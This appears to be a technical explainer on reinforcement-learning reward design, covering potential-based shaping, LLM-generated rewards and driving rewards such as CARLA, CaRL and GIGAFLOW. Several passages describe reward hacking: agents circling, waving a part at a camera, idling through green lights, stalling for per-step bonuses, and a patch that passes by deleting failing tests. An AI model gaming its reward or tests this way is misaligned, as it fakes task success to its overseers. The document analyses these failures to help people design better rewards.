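Preferences that meet these conditions give every history h a utility u(h), and the best policy is the one with the highest average utility. The designer can then reward each step with the change in utility it causes, much as RUDDER rewards changes in the predicted return. But this reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes it Markovian. In terms of utilities, it requires

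u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where t is a single step. Putting a step in front of a history must add a fixed amount and multiply the utility of the rest by a fixed factor between 0 and 1.

The passenger's rule breaks this axiom. An on-time trip with no jolts and one with a single jolt are equally acceptable, so they have the same utility. If a jolt were added to the start of each, only the first trip would still be acceptable, so their utilities would differ. Under the axiom, their utilities would stay equal for any choice of r and γ.

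### Which goals more memory can rescue

Adding information about the history to the state fixes many of these failures. Including the number of jolts makes the passenger's rule Markovian, and including the first tool does the same for the bolts. For the square root, the designer can store the running total and reward each step with the increase in its square root.

More generally, any score that depends only on what happens within one episode, such as a pass/fail verdict, becomes Markovian if the state includes the whole episode so far. A suitable reward therefore always exists in principle for tasks judged at completion, and the practical question is how much memory it needs. A language model's state usually includes the whole episode already, because it is the text written so far. But different histories then never lead to the same state, so the model must rely on the network to generalise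 across states.

Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express some goals that concern many episodes, such as keeping the variance of returns low. If a designer scores a policy by its average return minus four times the variance, a policy that always earns 0 scores 0, and one that always earns 2 scores 2. Choosing between them by coin toss at the start of each episode gives an average of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of −3. Under any reward, the expected return of the coin toss is halfway between those of the two policies, so no reward can rank it below both. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, identify independence as the axiom that rules out risk-sensitive goals.

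Bowling and colleagues discuss an apparent exception involving a variance penalty. A learner first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a heavy penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the state stores the first number, a Markovian reward can make this the best policy. That is enough if the designer needs only the best policy, but the reward still can't rank every policy by the average and variance of its total.

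Limits on averages also conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi company allows an average of at most one jolt per trip. A fast route causes two jolts, a slower route one, and a very slow route none. The company has to prefer the slower route to the fast one. But if it uses the very slow route for half its trips, it can use the fast route for the other half and stay within the limit, so its preference reverses.

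Some instructions concern what could happen rather than what did, such as Skalse and Abate's example "Always be able to return to the start." Whether a way back exists depends on how the environment works, so no one can determine it from a record of the past alone. A designer who knows the environment can list the states with no way back and penalise entering them, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment.

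Completeness raises a different difficulty. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan mention the view that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. A single reward has to trade one against the other at some rate, even if the designer believes no such rate exists.

A learner can still pursue many goals that no Markovian reward expresses. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constraints, strict priorities and risk. They also suggest that policy-gradient methods could directly maximise any smooth function of several average returns.

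### What a per-step approximation loses

Designers may use a per-step reward even when the goal depends on history. In the passenger example, an obvious choice is a reward of 1 for arriving on time, minus a penalty c for each jolt. At the junction, the expected reward is then 0.7 for the smooth road and 1 − c for the shortcut, whatever happened earlier. If c is below 0.3, the car always takes the shortcut and satisfies 50% of passengers. If c is above 0.3, it always takes the smooth road and satisfies 70%. No value of c leads it to the policy that satisfies 85%. Giving the car a jolt counter doesn't help unless the reward also uses the counter, because otherwise the penalty for a second jolt is the same as for the first.

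Learning the reward from people's verdicts can lead to the same error. Suppose passengers score an on-time trip 1 if it has at most one jolt and 0 if it has two, and trips with zero, one and two jolts are equally common. The fixed penalty that fits these scores best by least squares is 0.5 per jolt, so the reward penalises a first jolt that no passenger minded. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this, because no fixed penalty per jolt can reproduce the scores. The earlier theorems about recovering step rewards from totals rule this problem out by assumption. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markovian reward, and leave open how much such approximations can reduce performance in the worst case.

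A per-step reward can also turn a strict rule into a penalty that other rewards outweigh. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues simplified their robot's task by removing the water, then used demonstrations to learn a reward for each type of tile. A robot maximising this reward reached a charger and avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward, the highest-scoring path went through the lava. This is a single constructed example, and they acknowledge that a different discount factor could prevent the failure. But someone would have to notice the problem and make that change, whereas the rule "reach a charger without touching lava" works for both layouts as written.

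A reward function without memory may also reward the same achievement repeatedly. If the assembly robot gets a third of a point whenever the camera detects the part, it can earn more by waving the part in front of the camera than by putting it in the socket.

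## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

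*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to the task's own reward to speed up learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how this can fail with a robot footballer that gets an extra reward for reaching the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a track with four positions and a goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1 and the step into the goal gives 100, so riding straight to the goal from the far end returns 97. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions. A forward step then gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1, so one of each adds 1 to the return. Riding straight to the goal now returns 106, but without discounting, the return from riding back and forth grows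 without limit.

### Charging for lost progress

The remedy is to penalize steps back as well. The designer gives each position a number, called its *potential* and written Φ (phi), and adds the change in potential to the reward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track, the reward for a step forward is still 2, but the reward for a step back is now −1 − 3 = −4. A step forward and a step back therefore total −2, the same as before shaping.

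Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding it to the task reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever function of the state the designer chooses for Φ. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. Let Q*(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

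Q*(s, a) = average of [R + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γ·Φ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so the equation is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. That equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal action values under shaping. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the values of any policy. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best one before shaping therefore falls 5 points short afterwards.

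A designer may also want to reward particular actions, such as braking before a bend. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes an extension in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Shaping then lowers the value of each action by a different amount, Φ(s, a), which the learner has to add back before it compares actions.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that, under certain conditions, this remains true even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible. They compare potentials to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments, but, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out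 in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, no other form is safe in all of them.

### Where an episode stops

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of each state between the first and last is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels out. That leaves the potentials of the first and last states, and the learner's actions can affect only the last state.

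*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can make a learner prefer the wrong outcome. In its example, a learner starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can move to one of two states, each of which ends the episode. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the learner prefers the state that gives no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes the problem. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

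If the goal on the bicycle's track has zero potential, the last step is worth 100 − 9 = 91. Riding straight to the goal then returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping.

The same rule stops the assembly robot from collecting rewards by waving the part. Suppose the potential is 0 before any checks, 1/3 after the photograph and 2/3 after the gauge, with no discounting. The first photograph earns 1/3. Waving the part again earns nothing, because the reward machine's state doesn't change. The gauge earns another 1/3, and seating the part earns 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, for a total of 1. If the robot pushes the part into the socket straight after the photograph, it loses the 1/3 it had gained and finishes with 0.

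*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, because of this cancellation, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return after shaping if only reaching the goal is rewarded. An arm that stops two millimetres from the socket gets the same return as one that never moved. The paper's method therefore leaves non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, so the theorem does not apply to it.

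The cancellation also makes potential-based shaping useless to an algorithm that uses only each episode's total reward. In GRPO, all attempts at a problem start from the same state, so without discounting, the bonuses would add the same constant to every attempt's score, and subtracting the group average would remove it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm uses the rewards for individual steps, for example through a critic.

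### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value function that the learner is trying to find. On the three-by-three grid with γ = 0.9, suppose the designer uses the values of the shortest-route robot as the potential. Moving from the start to a neighbouring square then earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and so does every other move on a shortest route. Bumping into a wall at the start earns −0.07, and stepping back there from a neighbouring square earns −0.15. Every mistake shows up in the reward immediately, as it would with ideal RUDDER rewards. But a designer who knew the exact values could use them to choose the best moves without any training.

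Rough estimates can still help. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues tested shaping on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Every step cost 1, and a move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random one otherwise. Since the learner makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, they estimated the value of each square as

Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

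where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. Shaping with this potential sped up learning, and so did shaping with half of it, which is a much worse estimate of the value.

In another test, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential was

Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the five stages as equally long and assumes that the learner is halfway through the current one. If t is 40, collecting the first flag raises the potential from −36 to −28. The state records which flags the learner has, so each one pays only once. This potential also sped up learning.

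Wiewiora (2003) explains why the quality of the estimate matters in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by comparing two learners that use Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a table of action values. One learner receives the bonus, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to every action value in its table. Given the same experiences, both make identical changes to their tables, and they choose actions with the same probabilities under most standard rules. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as initial guesses for such a learner, which later experience can correct.

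Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are guessed too low, finding the goal for the first time can take exponentially long in the number of states and actions. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence is proved for tables and shouldn't be assumed for neural networks.

### What an imperfect learner does with the bonus

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tests this in a nine-by-nine grid world where a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode. The policies were trained with PPO, had no memory, and saw only a seven-by-seven area around the agent.

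The experiment compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal with potentials based on the shortest safe path. It also tested a one-sided bonus, which rewarded reductions in straight-line distance but did not penalize increases. The table gives averages over ten runs of each.

| Extra reward | Success after training | Deaths in lava early in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
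| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 29% |
| One-sided bonus | 0% | 8% |

The one-sided bonus failed as it had with the bicycle, producing policies that went round in loops. The same thing happened in all ten runs of an easier task with a wall instead of lava. The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the gap. The straight-line potential often led the agent toward the lava, and the agent's learning speed was not reliably different from its speed without shaping.

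The early deaths follow from the rule that every terminal state has a potential of 0. The other potentials were negative, rising from −1 at the start towards 0 near the goal. Halfway along, stepping into the lava earned an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12 under the straight-line potential. Dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus over a whole episode, so jumping into the lava is never optimal, but a policy that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward.

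Some runs failed for reasons that remain unclear. In the task with the wall, Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agent's view to five by five squares. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential then never learned, although every run without shaping did. With negative potentials and γ = 0.99, the agent gets a small positive reward for standing still, and in the failed runs an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. They shifted the potentials so that standing still gave a small negative reward, but two of ten runs still failed. These are two small tasks with one set of training settings, but they show that a bonus can satisfy the theorem and still make learning worse.

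### Teaching a humanoid to run

Potential-based shaping can be useful even when it barely speeds up learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They added rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. The robot earned these rewards on every step for holding the posture in the direct version, whereas in the potential-based version it earned them only for improving its posture and lost them when the posture got worse.

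The robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping, and scored slightly higher on the original running rewards. Its results also varied less, with a variance of 0.95 across ten runs compared with 1.91 for direct shaping. The methods differed more when the team multiplied the weights of the extra rewards by factors from 0.1 to 10. Large direct rewards, especially the one for staying upright, made the robot hold its posture at the expense of running, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the weights, which may matter more than slightly faster learning to designers who spend much of their time adjusting them.

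Jeon and colleagues changed the formula slightly. They found that discounting inside the bonus made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 there but kept 0.99 for the returns. With γ = 0.99, raising a posture score from 0.900 to 0.905 earns 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004, so the bonus penalises a small improvement. Setting γ to 1 in the bonus makes it positive for that improvement, but gains and losses no longer cancel fully. A robot that gains a bonus of 1 now and loses 1 on the next step keeps a net bonus of 0.01 after discounting. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they technically gave up the guarantee, so their results support the general idea of rewarding changes more than they support the theorem.

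### Shaping cannot repair the task reward

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so it also preserves any faults in the task reward. If a patch can pass the test suite by deleting the failing tests, deleting them remains optimal whatever potential the designer adds. A good potential might even help the learner find this exploit sooner.

*medR* (2026) designs rewards for learning medical treatment from past data. Its basic reward is whether the patient survives, and the paper argues that preserving the best policy helps only if that reward already describes ideal care. It therefore uses potentials that track a patient's health as part of the objective and does not aim to preserve the original one. A designer who does this has to defend the new objective on medical grounds, because the theorem does not justify it.

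### Learning the intermediate rewards

Designing a potential by hand takes knowledge of the task, so researchers have tried to automate it. Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that add a bonus to the task reward from methods that replace the reward. The theorem covers only potential-based bonuses added to the task reward.

Holmes and Chi's attention-based method, ARES, replaces the reward. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict an episode's return from its states and actions. To score a step, it sets the network's attention to all other steps to zero and uses the resulting prediction as that step's reward. The method needs only a fixed set of past episodes, which can come from random play. It sped up learning in several simulated control tasks, in some cases nearly matching training with immediate rewards.

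The step rewards don't have to add up to the true return, so the best policy may change. Holmes and Chi say that only the practical results justify the method. Their tests also favoured it, because they took tasks with a reward at every step and gave the total only at the end, so a suitable per-step reward already existed. No such reward exists for the passenger who tolerates one jolt, unless the state includes a jolt count.

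*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the guarantee. It builds a potential using a model that interprets images, then improves the potential throughout training. The potential can change without altering the best policy as long as each state's potential is the same when the learner arrives and when it leaves. If a state's potential rises from 3 to 5 in between, the learner gains 3 on arrival and loses 5 on departure, so the bonuses no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma warns that algorithms that reuse old experience can cause this mismatch by updating only one of the two terms.

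*Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns a potential for robot manipulation from a few demonstrations. The plain potential-based form could make training unstable, so the method adds a second potential that rises at each milestone, like the one for the flags. The milestones are part of the enlarged state, and the paper proves that the best policy stays the same.

The theorem allows any Φ, so a poor estimate of the true values can slow learning without changing the best policy. A shaping reward loses this guarantee only if it departs from the formula. Some work gives up the guarantee anyway because the true values are unknown. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments for this reason. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a paper on training models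 to write computer-checked proofs, treats a value-based potential only as a guide to what a good step reward should look like.

### Rewards scored or written by language models

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the same reasoning to scores from a language model. The model divides a task into subgoals and scores the learner's progress on the current one from 0 to 1, and this score serves as the potential. They argue that the best policies remain the best however wrong the scores are, and check this on a three-state task with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward.

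Their formula fails to cancel the bonuses when the subgoal changes, though. It scores the new state against the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts that state's score against the new subgoal. Suppose the learner finishes "open the door" with a score of 1 and moves on to "reach the exit" with a score of 0. It has gained 1 that no later step subtracts. The bonuses therefore reward finishing subgoals, including unnecessary ones. This matters because their test planner produced an average of eight subgoals per plan, of which 5.3 matched nothing in a plan written by hand, although they judged matches by shared words and may have missed some. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

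In other systems, such as Eureka and Text2Reward, a language model writes the reward function as code. Hounwanou and colleagues note that neither of these two keeps the guarantee, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says the same of its own generated rewards. It adds that a bonus given once per milestone can't accumulate but can still change which attempts score higher, while a bonus given on every step can favour long episodes.

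Suppose a software agent gets a reward of 1 for fixing a bug. It can fix the bug directly, which works 90% of the time, or write a new test first, which lowers its success rate to 70%. A one-off bonus of 0.3 for writing a test makes the worse approach score 1.0 on average, against 0.9 for the better one. A bonus of 0.01 per step for "working on the problem" is worse, because an agent that fixes the bug in 20 steps earns 1.2, while one that keeps working until a 200-step limit without fixing it earns 2.

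Automatic checks on the code don't detect such problems. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tests whether each candidate function runs and returns the right type of output, but this doesn't show that the function rewards the right behaviour. *RF-Agent* (2026) also uses training results. It gives the language model earlier reward functions, with the success rates and episode lengths they produced, and asks for a new function that will achieve a higher task score.

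That feedback can expose a reward that makes the agent stall, because the agent's success rate will be low. But it depends on a reliable task score and covers only the policies that training found. A designer can often avoid the problem by asking the language model to score each state instead of writing a complete reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that any reward that depends only on the state can serve as a potential. If the scores are used this way, the language model's mistakes may slow training or send it in the wrong direction, but they can't change which policy is best.

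## Driving: putting a value on a whole trip

Potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's best policies, so a designer first needs a task reward whose best policies are good. For a drive across town, this means deciding what every possible trip is worth, including trips that end late, in the wrong place or in a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers had done this and found serious faults in nearly all the rewards they tested.

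### Why a trip is hard to value

The value of a trip depends on progress, travel time, collisions, broken laws, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. A designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number. Passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and residents would weigh them differently, and the right weights may vary between regions. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward reflects all these interests, though *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed a metric for this. Much of a trip's value also depends on how it ends, which makes it hard to credit single actions and tempts designers to reward behaviour that merely looks like good driving.

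Even progress is hard to score. The obvious measure, the share of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels. The value of a partial trip may also depend on why the passenger is travelling, since someone who urgently needs medicine from a drugstore loses more by stopping short than someone who wants a snack.

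Other attributes lack a common unit. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a lost afternoon or a prison sentence. A driver who brakes late may frighten the passengers even when there was no danger, and surveying them about it after every ride would be disruptive and biased. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which some agencies already do for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would reduce a trip's value by $11.60. Using money removes the need for separate weights, but someone still has to decide how many dollars to subtract for frightening a passenger.

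### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 of them used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the centre of its lane, overtaking or steering straight. Such behaviour often goes with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none clearly separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

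They then calculated the return from nine of the rewards for two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave one point per metre of progress and a few points for gaining speed, and deducted at most 2 points for entering the opposite lane and 0.00002 for damage to the car. On a one-kilometre route, a successful trip scored 1,003, a crash halfway 501 and staying parked 0. A crash also ended the episode, so the car lost the chance to earn points for the remaining 500 metres. This gave a learner good reason to avoid crashes where it could, but even a car that was certain to crash would score more by setting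 off than by staying parked.

These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less. But no plausible change to the assumptions would close the 501-point gap in the CARLA example.

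### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can rank a parked car above a crash and still tolerate far too many crashes. Suppose a successful trip is worth +10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten scores

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = +4

on average, so this reward ranks it above staying parked. The *indifference point* is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If q is the chance of a crash and C is the size of the penalty, it satisfies

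(1 − q) × 10 − q × C = 0, so q = 10 / (10 + C)

| Penalty for a crash | Driving beats staying parked if crashes are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 trip in 6 |
| 990 | 1 trip in 100 |
| 999,990 | 1 trip in 100,000 |

People can often judge what crash rate is acceptable more easily than they can say how bad a crash is. They already make this judgement when they decide not to drive in a snowstorm.

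For the two rewards that had ranked the parked car above the crash, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked score equally on average. Under the more cautious reward, it was about 96%. Its trips were 40 metres long, so a car could crash roughly once per kilometre and still score as well as a parked one. They estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

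An indifference point is calculated from the reward, and a trained policy may crash much less often than the rate at that point. Designers also have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained policy crashes on almost every trip, so with a penalty of a million it may learn to stay parked and never practise driving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

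### Adjusting the reward until the car drives well

For eight of the papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward. In all eight cases, they had chosen some attributes and weights, trained a policy, watched it drive, then adjusted the reward and tried again until they were satisfied.

This trial-and-error design catches obvious failures, which may be why the published papers contain no spectacular loopholes. But it fits the task definition to one learning algorithm, and often to one length of training. A weight that prevents crashes after a day of training may have a different effect after a month. Using the resulting reward to compare algorithms also favours the one used to tune it. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a shaping reward kept separate from the task reward, and when watching the car teaches designers something about what they want.

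In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues confirmed through computational experiments that designers who choose a reward by trial and error can overfit it to a learning algorithm and its settings, so a reward chosen for one algorithm may be a poor choice for another. They also observed experts designing rewards and found the same overfitting. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, whereas a learner maximises the sum of rewards over an episode.

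### Rewarding arrival only

A designer can avoid most of these choices by rewarding only arrival. *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving* (Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette, 2021) gave a simulated car a reward of 1 if it reached its goal in time and 0 otherwise. To reach the goal, the car had to cross a virtual finish line within a metre of it and within 15 degrees of the road's direction. There was no other traffic.

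Random driving would almost never reach a distant goal, so training began with a goal one metre away. Each success moved the next goal a metre further, up to 100 metres, and each failure moved it a metre closer. The team trained separate policies for going straight, turning left and turning right, and a navigation system switched between them. On roads not used in training, the car's success rate was 82% for goals 100 metres away and 41% for goals 300 metres away. When failures did not move the goal closer during training, the success rate at 100 metres was only 2%.

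The car learned to slow down before turns, although no reward was based directly on speed. It also cut corners, which broke traffic rules. The time limit was meant to keep episodes short, but it also became part of how good driving was defined: the car had to average 9 km/h to cover 100 metres within 40 seconds, and it averaged 10.5 km/h.

### Why verdicts on trips reveal little about rare crashes

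Adding other traffic brings back the problem of crashes, which are too rare for trip-by-trip verdicts to measure easily. Suppose the acceptable risk is 1 crash in 100,000 trips. If a car's true risk were exactly that, its chance of completing n trips without a crash would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

A tester needs about 300,000 crash-free trips to be 95% confident that the risk of a crash is below 1 in 100,000 per trip, because at that risk the chance of completing so many trips without a crash is about 5%. If one crash happens, the number of trips needed rises to about 474,000. At twenty minutes a trip, 300,000 trips take more than 11 years of non-stop driving, and the tester must start again after a substantial change to the policy.

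Setting the penalty high enough to reflect how bad a crash is also makes the return much noisier for a learner. With the penalty of 999,990 from the table and a crash risk of 1 in 100,000, the return has a standard deviation of about 3,160, while a successful trip earns 10. A learner would need about ten million trips to estimate the average return with a standard error of 1.

A learner can reduce this problem by estimating the danger of a situation before any crash happens, as a critic does. It can also practise in a simulator, where crashes are harmless and it can make millions of trips. Most of the recent progress has come from simulators.

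### CaRL: paying for the completed route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a reward around the share of the route that the car completes. At each step, it is

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors are 1 while the car behaves well and fall below 1 when it breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A speeding car therefore earns less for the same progress. A collision ends the episode, so the car earns no reward for the rest of the route. T is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

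The total available is 100 points, so the car can't keep gaining reward by repeating the same behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues had seen this problem in an earlier system, Roach, which rewarded the car at every moment for matching a target speed. The target at a red light was zero, so a waiting car received the full reward. Lights in the simulator were often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red.

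They compared the two rewards at two batch sizes, where batch size is the amount of experience used for each update of the network. The table gives CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A designer who tested only the smaller batch would have chosen Roach's reward, which is the kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe. The best results for the two rewards, 34 and 38, are close. The simple reward's main advantage was that it kept working with large batches, which let the team train on 30 times as much experience. This raised the score to 64. The best system that imitated an expert driver scored 62, and a hand-written program scored 73, but the program had an unfair advantage because it knew in advance which kind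 of dangerous situation was coming.

CaRL's reward still fails the parked-car test. By its formula, a car that drives cleanly until it crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. A crash also loses the car fewer points the later it happens, from 51 at the halfway mark to 2 when 1% of the route is left. A larger T would fix this, but Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that early in training the car would not lose points for starting to drive.

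In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, episodes always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished early could crash without losing any reward. The team therefore added a small reward for every moment without a serious infraction. With this change, CaRL scored about 91 out of 100, just below the best rule-based system, which scored 92 to 93.

### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

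*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple using *self-play*, in which the same policy controls all the road users. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran tens of thousands of small worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Without any examples of human driving, the policy learned to merge, negotiate crowded junctions and turn around when the road was blocked.

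The reward, which they call minimalistic, has nine terms covering reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, red lights and time. During training, the weights varied at random between road users and each received its own weights as input, so the policy learned a range of driving styles and had to cope with reckless neighbours. A user can choose a cautious style after training. This makes it less important to settle on exact weights beforehand, but someone still has to choose the terms and, eventually, the weights for the car on the road.

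Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also capped red lights at ten seconds during training, because a learner may do better by running a long light than by waiting. Discounting makes a later arrival worth less. Suppose arriving is worth 1, running the light carries a penalty of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99 for each 0.3-second step. Running the light and arriving at once gives a return of 0.5. Waiting ten seconds gives about 0.72, but waiting a minute gives only 0.13. The team reports that the policy still waited at the longer lights that sometimes appeared in tests.

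In simulated traffic with every road user set to drive cautiously, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, the paper cites about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. GIGAFLOW can simulate 3 million kilometres, or 300,000 trips of ten kilometres each, in about 25 minutes. Simulation therefore largely removes the difficulty of counting rare crashes, but only for crashes that happen in the simulator. In this test, the other road users were copies of the same careful policy, and the car didn't have to recognise anything through a camera.

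Tests with other traffic are more informative. In 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded human driving, the policy had 187 collisions. The team reviewed them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. It also beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, even though the benchmarks use different criteria for good driving. For example, CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all.

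### What simple rewards leave out

Given enough practice, a policy trained with simple rewards can now reach its destination in simulated traffic with few collisions. Getting it to drive the way other people expect is harder with such rewards. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

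Policies trained by self-play received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. If a parked car scores 0, driving scores the same on average as staying parked when half the trips end in a crash and half reach the goal. The trained policy caused a collision in only 2.1% of test scenarios, because a car that can avoid a crash gets more reward by doing so. But it drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps.

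Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving reduced these collisions to 0.7%. The team first trained a separate policy to imitate the recordings, then penalised the self-play policy for choosing actions with very different probabilities from the imitator's:

training loss = usual reinforcement learning loss + λ · D(imitator ‖ policy)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With three hours of recordings, 0.6% of scenarios had an at-fault collision. Only 2% of those collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% of collisions without human data. The car left more space and took longer to arrive. It also left the road more often, in 1.2% of scenarios instead of 0.6%.

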